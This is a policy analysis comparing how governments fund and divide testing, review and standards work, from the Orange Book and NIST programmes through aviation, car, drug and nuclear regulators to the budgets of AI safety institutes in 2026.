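Many companies had helped to shape the Orange Book and thought they knew how to pass its evaluations. A 1982 draft even named some products as examples for each class, and it listed IBM's RACF, which controlled access to files on mainframes, under C2. In 1984 the evaluators gave RACF a C1, the class below, apparently because it didn't stop a new file from containing the remains of a deleted one. A rival product that did prevent this received a C2.

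Lipner thinks IBM should have seen that problem coming, but other requirements were much less clear. Later drafts had dropped the examples, and the evaluators, who mostly hadn't written the text, had to work out what it meant. For instance, the text required access controls on "named objects", and evaluators had to decide whether these included the channels that programs use to send each other messages. They also had to decide whether the rules on logging in applied to computer operators, who could walk up to the machine anyway. An online forum for such questions collected more than 2,500 entries between 1985 and 2000, including one from 1988 that defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels may be relevant to system security".

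The evaluators also wanted more paperwork than companies had expected. The Orange Book required little design documentation at the C2 and B1 levels, but by the mid-1980s evaluators insisted they couldn't understand a product without it. Companies hired people to write documents for the evaluators that the companies' own engineers didn't use.

Delegating the tests wouldn't have ended these arguments, because somebody still has to answer questions about a standard and give every laboratory the same answer. When the US moved to commercial laboratories, government agencies kept issuing interpretations. A government that pays for an AI standard should therefore budget for a few people who understand the tests well enough to interpret the standard and settle disputes for as long as it is in use.

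### Government testers and commercial laboratories

Several European countries adopted their own criteria around 1990 and let commercial laboratories do the evaluations. In *Trends in Government Endorsed Security Product Evaluations*, Richard Smith, who worked for a security company, counted the evaluations on official American, British and Australian lists. He found 242 completed between 1984 and 1999 under all the criteria combined. The table compares his averages with ones calculated from Lipner's yearly figures for the Orange Book.

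| Period | Orange Book evaluations per year | All listed evaluations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1989 | 2.7 | About 3 |
| 1990–1993 | 4.8 | More than 10 |
| From 1994 | 8.2 (to 1998) | About 30 (to 1999) |

The American centre never completed more than six evaluations in a year before 1994. It completed 17 in 1994 and 11 in 1995, but was down to three a year by 1998. Smith puts a typical year at about five and attributes the low number to limited staff, since the centre originally did every evaluation itself. Warner had feared such a backlog. Weak demand for the more secure classes must also have kept the number down, and Smith's and Lipner's figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

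The laboratories also seem to have been cheaper. In the mid-1990s, a company informally estimated that a B1 evaluation had cost $2.5 million, while the usual estimate for a roughly comparable evaluation under the European criteria was $1 million. Neither figure is broken down, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from testing and how much from changes companies had to make to their products.

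The comparison is a poor measure of what delegation achieved, because too many other things differed. The Orange Book required a fixed set of features in each class, whether or not a product needed them. Under the European criteria, the company listed the security features it wanted evaluated, so it could submit a product largely unchanged. The European criteria also suited firewalls and encryption devices much better than the Orange Book did. In the 1990s, products other than operating systems accounted for about 14 evaluations a year, compared with 8 for operating systems.

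The British government also created demand by requiring companies to go through a British evaluation before selling it security products. Smith writes that the US government didn't enforce its own rules, though Lipner points out that by the 1990s an American agency would have struggled to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 rating. The larger total also comes from several countries with several laboratories rather than one office.

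Repeat evaluations also accounted for some of the growth. On average, 38% of the evaluations completed each year from 1987 covered either a new version of a product that had already been evaluated or the same product under another country's criteria. For example, Microsoft's Windows NT 3 got an American rating in 1995 and a European one in 1996. If 38% also applied to the busy years after 1994, about 19 of the 30 evaluations a year were of new products.

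Governments dealt with the duplication by agreeing on the Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999. Under a 1998 agreement, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the US accepted many of each other's results, and all of them used commercial laboratories. But in late 1999, American laboratories' first estimates for a Common Criteria evaluation were two to three times as high as British ones, and it took a lot of negotiation to narrow the gap. Companies went where the price was lowest, which keeps costs down but gives laboratories a reason to be easy on their clients.

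### Evaluated products under attack

The number of evaluations kept rising under the Common Criteria, but the products don't seem to have become harder to attack. In the late 1990s, people began finding weaknesses in commercial software as a business. According to Lipner, their results showed that evaluated products fared no better than others.

This is the most important finding for anyone considering Warner's plan, although the evidence for it could be better. Lipner gives no attack rates, and a fair comparison would have to allow for the fact that attackers prefer popular products, whose makers were also the ones who could afford an evaluation. But the countries running the scheme, which had every reason to defend it, came to much the same view. Some were questioning its effectiveness by 2005, and they eventually decided that detailed examinations based on design documents had brought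 no benefit.

The finding doesn't favour government testing either. The early Common Criteria evaluations were very like the Orange Book ones, with the same heavy documentation, and nobody has shown that products tested by the government's own staff held up better. The main fault was probably that testers checked whether a product had the required features and whether its documents described it properly, while attackers looked for mistakes in the code.

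In response, the Common Criteria countries now specify only a narrow set of security features for each type of product, and the tests that will show whether those features work. In 2014 the American scheme went further and announced that broad evaluations of whole operating systems, the centre's main business since 1983, didn't improve security enough to justify their cost. The new tests should be easier for two laboratories to repeat, but they give a buyer much less information, because a product can pass all of them and still have a serious weakness elsewhere.

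AI red teaming has an advantage here because red teamers attack the product. A standard could easily lose this advantage if it let assessors check only that a company has a red-teaming procedure and has written a report. A government could find out sooner than the Common Criteria countries did whether its standard was working. It would need to record, from the first year, successful attacks on assessed and unassessed models and how widely people used each model.

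### Laboratories test and government reviews every result

The US government delegated the testing of encryption products to accredited laboratories but kept the final decision on whether to certify them. NIST runs the programme jointly with Canada's cybersecurity agency. It covers cryptographic modules, the parts of a device or program that encrypt data. A company hires a laboratory to test its module against a federal standard. The laboratory then sends the government its results and a signed letter recommending approval, according to NIST's *Modules In Process*. Government reviewers examine the submission and send back comments, which the laboratory may have to answer with more tests, before they issue a certificate.

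The companies pay for most of this. They pay the laboratory, and in 2026 NIST charges them $16,000 to $19,000 to review a full submission, about twice as much as in 2019. So the government checks every result at little apparent cost to taxpayers.

The weak point has been a shortage of reviewers. NIST began accepting modules under the current version of the standard in 2022, but only 19 had passed by February 2024, according to *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue* by Corsec, a consultancy that works on these applications. NIST then offered interim certificates to clear the queue, which meant giving up part of the check that the government had kept for itself. These certificates lasted two years instead of five and came with a less rigorous review, according to *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) by the testing laboratory atsec.

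The queue was still long in autumn 2025, when Lawlor (2025) counted 236 modules on NIST's list and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 staff. In early 2026 an official said that the last 30 approvals had taken an average of 348 days. CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) also reports that the backlog had fallen from nearly two years in 2020 to about six months, which the official said had happened despite staff losses. The part of NIST that runs the programme had lost about 89 people in a year and had 289 left, and fees don't help much if an agency can't hire or keep the staff they are meant to fund.

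One Amazon module, for example, spent 377 days on the list, including 329 waiting for a review to start, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. The review took 25 days, and the exchange of comments took another 23.

Waits have become much shorter since then. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* showed 181 modules, of which only 13 were waiting for a review to start. Nine of those had joined the queue in the previous five weeks. The other four, all storage drives from SK hynix, had been there since 2025, and the list doesn't include a reason. About 70 modules were under review, and about 50 were back with the laboratories to address comments, so the laboratories cause some of the remaining delay. NIST eventually wants to approve modules within days, and Celi, Calis and colleagues (2026) describe a project to automate part of the work.

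Even two checks can miss a serious problem. In 2009, researchers found the same fatal flaw in many self-encrypting USB drives that had all been through this process, according to *Computer Security Product Evaluations*, a page on Richard Smith's website, Cryptosmith.

A similar arrangement for frontier models would recreate Warner's backlog at a later stage, with officials reading reports instead of running tests. A 348-day wait is annoying for a storage drive, but a frontier model could be out of date by then. A government that wants to check laboratories' work on AI would probably make better use of its reviewers by doing spot checks instead of reading every report, and by fully reviewing only models that might be kept off the market.

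### Government tests every algorithm itself

NIST's face recognition tests show that a government can test almost a whole industry's products if it has a suitable test. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have never seen. The tests are free and open to developers worldwide, and NIST doesn't need to know how the software works, according to Grother, Ngan and Watson in *State of the Art in Biometrics*. Biometric Update's *What is the FRVT* reports that developers submitted 814 algorithms for one of the tests between 2017 and September 2022. That is well over 100 a year, while AISI tests about 15 frontier systems a year.

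In that test, software compares two photographs and decides whether they show the same person. It gives each pair a similarity score, and NIST sets the score needed for a match so that the software wrongly matches different people at a fixed rate, such as one time in a million. NIST then measures how often the software fails to match two photographs of the same person. NIST tests every developer's software with the same photographs and false-match rate, so the results are easy to compare. For one American company, Rank One Computing, the failure rate fell from 28% in 2017 to less than 0.2% in 2023.

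Grother and colleagues describe this kind of testing as inexpensive. They presumably mean the cost of adding another algorithm, because NIST also has to pay for staff and computers and look after millions of photographs. Each comparison has a correct answer, which saves NIST most of the labour that goes into an AISI evaluation. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a developer can enter most of the tests only once every four months, which also limits NIST's workload.

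Because its tests cover so many developers, NIST can report on the industry in ways that no company could. In 2018 it reported results for 127 algorithms from 39 developers, which it called "the bulk of the industry", and found that in four years software had become 20 times better at searching a database for a matching photograph. In 2019 NIST measured how error rates varied between demographic groups, and its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Demographic Effects Report* covers nearly 200 algorithms and more than 18 million images. Unlike AISI's comparison of safeguards, NIST's published results name the developers, so buyers can use them to choose a product. NIST's biometric evaluations also give standards bodies data to work from.

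Grother and colleagues point out that these tests, which use stored images, leave out camera failures and the decisions people make after a match. Those decisions can matter more than the algorithm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US linked to face recognition mistakes. One man spent 17 months in custody after software matched him to a grainy picture of someone in a hood and police arrested him without corroborating evidence. A better score in NIST's test wouldn't have made that picture reliable. The report suggests strict rules for the people who use the software, which would be a process standard.

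Some AI tests could work in the same way, especially question sets with definite answers, but this would be much harder for tests of whether a model can help with hacking or biological weapons. Developers of frontier models are unlikely to hand them over as readily as companies hand over face-matching software. If NIST instead sends its questions to the developer's computers, it has to trust the developer not to keep them. AISI's most useful tests also need specialists to work on each model, so testing each additional model adds a significant cost.

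### A test that developers run themselves

Another NIST programme, the Text Retrieval Conference, costs the government less per participant. Since 1992, it has given companies and universities a shared collection of documents and a set of search requests. Participants run their own search software and send in the results, and NIST has people judge which documents are relevant.

In a 2010 study for NIST, the American research institute RTI International estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners had spent on the programme produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits for American researchers in the field, including those in companies. The study is more useful to a budget-holder than the studies of standards and national growth, because it covers one programme and the people who used it. But the estimate depends partly on researchers' own judgements of what the programme was worth to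 them, and NIST had an interest in the result.

Tests for dangerous abilities may not bring the same return. Researchers gained a lot from reusing the documents and judgements to improve their own software, and AISI can't allow that with a test it has to keep secret. A public test of something less sensitive, such as whether a model responds "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer, would be a closer match, and a government might want developers to practise on it as much as they liked.

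## How aviation, car, drug and nuclear regulators divide the work

Most companies in the computer-security programmes wanted an evaluation so that they could sell to governments. Makers of aircraft, cars, drugs and nuclear reactors have less choice, because American law sets safety requirements for their products, whoever the buyer is. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) apply these requirements. All four agencies write rules, check products and pay for research, but they differ greatly in how much of the checking they leave to companies.

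### Four budgets on one scale

The table draws on the agencies' latest requests to Congress: FAA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, NHTSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027*, FDA's *Fiscal Year 2027* and NRC's *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. Congress approved the 2026 figures, while the administration requested the 2027 figures. Each percentage is a share of the table's three categories combined, not of the agency's whole budget.

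| Agency and programme | Fiscal year | Rules and standards | Testing, review and oversight | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NRC, all nuclear programmes | 2026 | $19m (5%) | $337m (80%) | $66m (16%) |
| NRC, all nuclear programmes | 2027 request | $16m (4%) | $325m (82%) | $55m (14%) |
| NHTSA, vehicle safety | 2026 | $17m (30%) | $16m (27%) | $24m (42%) |
| FAA, aviation safety and research | 2026 | $1,800m, including oversight (86%) | Included at left | $290m (14%) |
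| FAA, aviation safety and research | 2027 request | $1,836m, including oversight (92%) | Included at left | $165m (8%) |
| FDA, human drugs | 2026 | $2,498m for all three | Included at left | Included at left |
| FDA, human drugs | 2027 request | $2,537m for all three | Included at left | Included at left |

Only the NRC separates all three kinds of work in every programme. In 2026 it had nearly $18 for licensing and oversight for every dollar it had for writing rules. Its licensing money also pays for some work on standards, including $6.1 million for guidance, codes and standards in the 2027 request for licensing new reactors. Counting that as rule-writing would raise the share for rules from 4% to between 5% and 6%. Warner was right that a rule costs little compared with examining products one by one, but a regulator that has to enforce its rules still pays for most of the examining.

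The NHTSA percentages are much less reliable. Two-thirds of its $200 million for vehicle safety in 2026 was for administration, including staff pay, and the budget doesn't divide this among the three kinds of work. The rulemaking line also pays for fuel economy rules, and the budget doesn't show which line pays for crash ratings. Another table in the same document puts vehicle safety research at $36.6 million, plus $70 million from a temporary infrastructure programme. Using those figures would raise research from 42% of the total to about three-quarters. NHTSA's 2027 request doesn't divide the money at all.

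The FAA's $1.8 billion covers pilots, mechanics, airlines and dangerous cargo as well as aircraft designs, and a separate policy office manages how rules are drafted. The closest figure for aircraft alone is the $379.2 million that the Aircraft Certification Service received for 2026, according to the *FY27 THUD Appropriations Letter* from AIA, an aerospace trade association. Even this smaller budget covers both writing standards and approving designs. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that a House committee's proposal for the Aircraft Certification Service included extra money for training inspectors.

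The FDA organises its budget by type of product, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget*, so the drugs figure combines spending on rule-writing, reviews, inspections and research. The agency's toxicology research centre has its own budget line, $71.8 million in 2026, but the centre also serves programmes other than drugs.

None of these budgets includes what companies spend. Boeing pays the employees who check its designs for the FAA, carmakers pay for their own crash tests, and drug companies pay for clinical trials. Low public spending on testing may therefore mean that companies are doing much of it.

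Research seems to be easier to cut than oversight. For 2027, the administration proposed cutting NRC research by 17% but licensing and oversight by only 4%. It proposed cutting the FAA's research account by 43% and increasing funding for aviation safety by 2%. The NRC says part of its cut reflects the need to move resources from preparing for new kinds of reactor to licensing them. AISI would probably face the same pressure if a law gave it a queue of models to approve and a deadline for each.

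### Aircraft makers' employees act for the government

The FAA sets safety standards for aircraft, and a manufacturer has to show that each new design meets them. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on the tests and calculations that will count as proof. The FAA then decides which evidence its own engineers will check and which it will leave to the manufacturer's staff.

Large manufacturers have an Organization Designation Authorization from the FAA, which allows selected employees to approve evidence, issue some certificates and carry out some inspections on the agency's behalf. The company pays these employees, but the FAA supervises them and makes the final decision on a new design. The government gets engineers who know the aircraft well, without having to hire them. But even with this help and almost 7,500 people in its own safety organisation, the FAA reports a growing backlog of aircraft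 certifications.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a wrong reading from a single sensor set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development. A panel of experts from several countries' aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about the system to assess it properly, partly because the information it received was incomplete and scattered across documents. About 45 FAA staff were then supervising about 1,500 Boeing employees who did work the FAA had delegated to them.

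The House Transportation Committee's harsher report of September 2020 found that Boeing had played down MCAS to avoid expensive pilot training and that FAA managers had sometimes sided with the company against the agency's own experts. It also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of employees with delegated authority reported feeling undue pressure. Boeing and the FAA had both maintained that the aircraft met the rules. The committee thought this made matters worse, because the rules had allowed a dangerous aircraft to pass.

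Congress changed the system in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee who does delegated work, and managers who interfere with them can face fines. The FAA must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates safety decisions that rely on those assumptions. A separate FAA office, which Congress had ordered weeks before the first crash, tries to keep supervision consistent across companies.

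These changes dealt mainly with design. In January 2024 a panel came off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it, and the FAA responded by limiting production and sending more inspectors. The agency's 2027 budget request includes $5.3 million for 45 more people to oversee manufacturers and aircraft operators, partly to put more inspectors on the factory floor at Boeing and elsewhere.

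Delegation was common during decades in which flying became much safer, so it alone does not explain the crashes. The more specific problem was that the FAA had too few people who understood an important new feature. The AI agency that Amodei has proposed could have the same shortage if it delegated most of its tests. The developers' testers would also need protection from managers trying to meet a launch date.

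### Carmakers certify their own cars

A carmaker can sell a new model without NHTSA's approval. It certifies that the car meets federal safety standards and decides what testing it needs to support that claim. NHTSA then buys a sample of new cars and pays laboratories to test them. If a car fails, NHTSA can investigate and require a recall. It can also order a recall for a dangerous defect that no standard covers.

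The arrangement costs the government little. NHTSA's enforcement budget line is $15.7 million, or about a dollar for each of the roughly 16 million new vehicles Americans buy in a year. That line excludes most staff costs, but it also covers work on defects, recalls and odometer fraud.

NHTSA runs its crash ratings separately from compliance testing. A compliance test checks whether a car meets the legal minimum, while the ratings use stars to show how well different models protect people. The ratings therefore give carmakers a commercial reason to do better than the law requires.

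Research supports both kinds of test. NHTSA's researchers investigate real crashes to find out how people were hurt, then run experiments on how much force the body can withstand. They use the results to build crash-test dummies and computer models of the body, and then to develop test procedures and ways of measuring injury. They are still working on dummies that better represent people of different sexes, sizes and ages. Without this research, two laboratories could get the same measurement even if it had little to do with whether a passenger would survive.

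NHTSA's methods for automated driving are much less mature. Its researchers are still developing ways to evaluate the safety of these systems and checking whether existing tools will work for new vehicle designs. The same agency therefore applies settled standards to seat belts and funds basic research on automated driving.

Copying the car system for frontier models would be harder. NHTSA can buy a car and take it apart, but a government that buys access to a released model gets the version with the safeguards on.

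### Drug companies run the trials and the FDA reviews them

A drug company designs and pays for its own clinical trials. It has to send the FDA its laboratory and animal results before it tests a new drug on people, and the FDA can stop a trial that looks too dangerous. If the results are good, the company applies for approval. The FDA's doctors, statisticians and other specialists then examine the evidence and often reanalyse the data themselves. Its inspectors can also visit the places where the company ran its trials or plans to make the drug.

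This costs the public much less than running the trials would, but it is still expensive. Industry fees provided $1.8 billion of the FDA's $2.5 billion for human drugs in 2026, or 73%. In return, the FDA accepts targets for how quickly it works. For most drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to decide on 90% of applications within ten months of the end of a 60-day initial check, and it met that deadline for 96% of applications from 2024. It missed a target in 2023, when applications for drugs based on known ingredients rose by 64%.

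Fees can't entirely replace public money. By law, the FDA has to spend a minimum amount from its ordinary budget before it can collect and use fees. Its 2027 request includes $41.6 million to stay above these minimums, including $24.2 million for drugs. A similar condition would make sense for AI, because a finance ministry might otherwise treat developers' fees as a reason to cut the public grant.

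The FDA also uses standards that other bodies write, especially for medical devices. A manufacturer can declare that its device meets a standard the FDA has recognised, instead of submitting some of the evidence the FDA would otherwise want. The FDA may recognise only part of a standard, and it still reviews whatever the standard doesn't cover.

The FDA's own laboratories do work that companies would have little reason to pay for. For example, they test for counterfeit drugs and check whether medicines in government emergency stockpiles are still good after their expiry dates. A manufacturer would rather sell a new batch than prove that the old one still works. The FDA estimates that the stockpile tests saved the government more than $5 billion in 2025 because it didn't have to replace the medicines, which is about twice the agency's annual budget for human drugs.

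The FDA also relies on some inspections by foreign regulators instead of repeating them, which saved it an estimated $21 million. Government AI institutes could rely on each other's results in the same way if they trusted each other's methods and the developer allowed them to share the details.

### The NRC reviews every reactor

The NRC examines a reactor's design and site before construction and licenses the plant and the people who operate it. For 2027 it requested $15.4 million and 49 full-time staff to review seven applications to build advanced reactors. That is about $2.2 million and seven people per application, and some of the reviews will take more than a year.

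The NRC continues to oversee plants after they open. It expects 95 power reactors to be operating in 2027 and plans to spend $65.1 million and 280 staff-years inspecting them, or about three staff-years per reactor. Operators also report safety indicators to the agency and need its permission for many changes. It forecasts 522 licence amendments and exemptions in 2027, more than five per reactor.

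Some of the NRC's reviews cover a method or a design feature instead of a whole plant. A supplier can submit a "topical report" describing a method, such as a new way to calculate how fuel behaves in an accident. Once the NRC has approved the method, companies can refer to it in later applications without defending it again. The agency expects to review about 20 of these reports for existing reactors in 2027, at a cost of roughly $150,000 each. An AI institute could review a developer's test method in the same way, which would cost less than testing every model and wouldn't require an international committee to agree first.

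The NRC also has something close to a standard for red teaming. It defines a set of hypothetical attackers, called the design-basis threat, that every nuclear plant must be able to defeat, and it compares this set with current intelligence. Inspectors then stage mock attacks on the plants. Warner's proposal left open how a government would set a required level of resistance. The government could specify an attacker's skills, tools and time, and require a model's safeguards to hold against that attacker. It would have to make the attacker stronger over time, and officials could use secret information to decide how.

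The NRC has its own research office, so it doesn't have to rely on operators for technical advice. The office studies subjects such as how materials age, how fires spread and how people make mistakes, and maintains computer models of severe accidents. Companies generally pay for licensing and inspections through fees for each service. Most research money comes from annual fees that all licence holders must pay, so an operator can't stop paying because it dislikes a finding. Taxpayers fund the preparation of rules for advanced reactors, which have few licence holders to charge.

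The NRC is much less strict with smaller dangers. About 40 states have agreed to regulate many uses of radioactive material themselves, such as those in hospitals and factories, and the NRC periodically reviews their programmes. So it inspects 95 reactors itself but supervises state inspectors for thousands of less dangerous users.

### What explains the differences

The number of products limits how closely a government can inspect each one. It can afford three staff-years for each reactor, but not for each model of car. Frontier models are closer to reactors in number. AISI has tested about 15 systems a year, which would take 45 inspectors at the NRC's rate, fewer than the technical staff AISI already has. However, NRC inspectors can get to know a plant over decades, whereas AISI's testers have to start again with a new model every few weeks. Companies also build many products on each model,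 and checking those would be more like NHTSA's job. The NRC's arrangement with the states suggests that a government could use different methods for models and for the products built on them.

Regulators also tend to do more before a sale when a single failure could kill many people. NHTSA can learn from crashes and order a recall, but waiting for accidents would be unacceptable with reactors. Frontier models may call for either approach, depending on the failure. A model that gives bad advice resembles a faulty car, since the developer can find the fault in use and correct it, but one that helps someone make a biological weapon calls for precautions more like the NRC's. A developer can switch off a closed model much faster than a carmaker can repair a million cars, but it can't recall published weights at all. The NRC can estimate the chance of an accident from decades of data on how pumps,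 valves and operators fail. AI testers have no comparable record, so they can't yet say how much safer a reactor-style review would make a model.

Slow reviews are tolerable when the technology is stable. The NRC schedules 12 or 18 months to review plants that may run for several decades, and the FDA takes about a year to review a drug that doctors may prescribe for much longer. Frontier models go out of date too quickly for that, but AISI's full evaluations take only weeks, so an approval system might be workable if developers produced most of the evidence during training, as drug companies do during trials. But an approved drug keeps the same active ingredient, while a developer can change a model's safeguards or give it new tools overnight. The 737 MAX shows how dangerous changes to an existing product can be. Boeing was updating an aircraft from the 1960s, and regulators didn't examine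 the dangerous change closely enough.

All four agencies can demand information. The FAA, FDA and NRC can refuse approval if they don't get it, and NHTSA can require crash reports from makers of automated vehicles even though it doesn't approve cars in advance. AISI is weaker than any of them because it depends on developers' consent. A legal right to information would help if a developer refused access, but it would solve less than it does in medicine. A drug trial measures whether patients get better or worse, while developers and outside evaluators of frontier models still disagree about what evidence would establish that a model is safe.

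The source of the money is partly a political choice. Fees are due to cover about 85% of the NRC's 2027 budget. About 95% of the FAA's operating money comes from a trust fund supported by taxes on tickets and fuel, so passengers pay for much of it. General taxation pays for NHTSA's vehicle safety work. Fees would be easy to collect from frontier developers because they are few and large. But if four of them paid equally, losing one would cut the regulator's fee income by a quarter. An AI developer could also respond to British fees by releasing its model late in Britain, or not at all, and lose only a small part of its market, whereas a reactor operator can't move its plant to a country with lower fees.

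## How governments divide their AI budgets now

The AI institutes are far smaller than the four American regulators and publish much less about how they divide their money. The AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, gives one yearly figure for everything it does. The table lists the main public figures up to November 2026. Three of the six American figures ($56 million, $73 million and $27 million) come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, and the AISI figure comes from the institute itself.

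"Appropriated" means Congress has granted the money. A request is only what the administration has asked for. An authorisation would let Congress grant money later but wouldn't oblige it to.

| Programme | Period | Testing and research | Standards | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: AISI | Each financial year | £66m | Included at left | Funded |
| UK: assurance fund | Announced in 2025 | – | £11m in total, for assurance tools | Announced |
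| US: all AI work at NIST | Fiscal 2026 | $56m | Included at left | Appropriated |
| US: all AI work at NIST | Fiscal 2027 | $73m | Included at left | Request |
| US: CAISSI only | Fiscal 2026 | Up to $10m | Included at left | Appropriated |
| US: CAISSI only, with loan | Fiscal 2026 | About $15m | Included at left | Appropriation plus part of a loan |
| US: CAISSI only | Fiscal 2027 | $27m | Included at left | Request |
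| US: CAISSI only | Each year, 2027–2032 | $20m | Included at left | Authorisation in a committee bill |
| EU: outside help with evaluations | 2025 tender | €9.1m over three years | – | Estimated contract value |
| EU: grants to four groups for standards work | Yearly average | – | €4.2m, mostly not for AI | Paid |
| Canada: AI Safety Institute | From 2024 | C$50m over five years | Included at left | Budgeted |
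| Canada: AI standards programme | 2021–2026 | – | C$8.6m over five years | Budgeted |

CAISSI is part of NIST, so adding up the American rows would count some of the money twice.

### Britain

AISI's £66 million pays for more than 100 technical staff and for policy and operations teams. It may not cover all of AISI's computing, because the institute also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of publicly funded computers. AISI also has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers, but it doesn't say over what period, so the grants' share of the yearly budget can't be calculated.

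Some of the £66 million pays for work that supports the development of standards. AISI's staff maintain Inspect and coordinate the international measurement network. The same staff also test models, so only a record of their time would show how much of the budget goes to each kind of work.

Outside AISI, Britain spreads its spending on AI standards over several bodies. The government launched the AI Standards Hub in 2022 to help companies and charities find standards and take part in writing them. The Alan Turing Institute leads it, with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory. In September 2025, DSIT announced £11 million for new ways of checking AI products, which should help the third-party assessors that Warner's plan would need. Even if DSIT spent the whole fund in one year, that would be only a sixth of AISI's budget, so Britain seems to have done roughly the opposite of what Warner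 advised.

### What the American figures cover

For 2026, Congress required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science, including "up to" $10 million to expand its work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. NIST could therefore give CAISI less than $10 million, but couldn't spend less than $55 million on AI overall. NIST's own figures are slightly higher, at $56 million for all its AI work and a base of $11 million for CAISI.

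The figure of about $15 million comes from IFP, a Washington think tank. It includes half of a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a government fund for improving federal technology. The loan covers both 2025 and 2026, so a budget for 2027 shouldn't include it. The government made the loan for evaluation tools and the safe use of AI by federal agencies, a narrower purpose than the centre's current mandate.

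The request for 2027 would more than double the centre's budget, to $27 million. Of the extra $16 million, $11 million would pay for rapid testing of American and foreign models, and $5 million for research and publishing evaluations of frontier models. *NIST Budget Update*, a June presentation by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), puts the centre's proposed budget at $28 million, apparently because it counts the whole increase in NIST's AI budget as the centre's.

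The planned hiring also favours testing. NIST wants 34 new posts, including five research scientists, five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. One post is for an "AI Standards Architect". Job titles are a crude guide, because an evaluation scientist may also help to write a test standard, but the list does not look like a plan to expand standards-setting. Most of the technical posts pay about $144,000 or $169,000 a year, far less than frontier developers offer, so NIST may struggle to fill them even if Congress provides the money.

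NIST's AI funding outside the centre would barely grow, from $45 million in 2026 to $46 million in 2027. The budget doesn't show how this money is split between guidelines, benchmarks, standards and other research. The centre's share of NIST's AI money would rise from about 20% to 37%.

The same request would cut fundamental and applied measurement research at NIST by $52.9 million, more than three times what it would add for AI. Little of that research is about AI, so the effect on AI standards could be small. But other countries trust NIST's standards partly because it knows a lot about measurement, and a larger testing team wouldn't replace that knowledge.

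Appropriations also differ from what an agency spends in a year. Congress gave NIST $51 million for AI in 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million of it to staff, contracts and other costs. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, about $14 million more than Congress had provided for that year. The appropriation grew by 10% from 2025 to 2026, while the amount NIST planned to commit in 2026 was more than 80% above what it had committed in 2025.

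Congress hadn't settled the 2027 budget by mid-November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of its funding bills on 12 November. The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, a cut of $119 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. Under that smaller total, any extra money for the centre would have to come from another NIST programme.

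ABC News puts the centre's $10 million at about one-eighth of AISI's budget. IFP calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain as a share of total government spending. That isn't a useful target, because testing a model costs about the same for a large government as for a small one, and both institutes test many of the same models. The centre's funding needs depend on how many models it has to test and how thoroughly. IFP's own estimate for a fully equipped centre is $84 million, close to AISI's budget.

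### How CAISSI's work changed in 2026

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that gave other agencies the lead in testing models for hacking ability. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks. These agencies also had to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

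A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. If the model does, the developer can give the government access up to 30 days before releasing it more widely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). The government and the developer then choose trusted partners to use the model early, partly to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The NSA's director decides which models are covered, working with officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the cybersecurity agency, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*.

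Developers don't have to take part. The law firm Latham & Watkins stresses in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* that the order doesn't require a licence or a check before release.

The order also gives NIST some of the work, but the NSA has a larger role and its budget is classified, so the table leaves out whatever the NSA spends on testing AI. Total American spending on tests could be rising even if CAISI's budget stays the same, and nobody outside government can tell by how much.

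Very little is public about the tests themselves. The campaign group Protect Democracy asked for the records and sued to get them. The government handed over 132 pages, but the AI critic Gary Marcus writes that these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

CAISSI's own results also became harder to see. By 10 June, the administration had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The centre still published an assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI in July and the DualChem benchmark with Scale AI in October. Neither was a routine report on a new American model, which American buyers would probably find most useful.

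The centre also lost two directors. The Commerce Department hired one in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a department official said everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary, and that other officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and NIST's director was running it alongside the rest of his agency.

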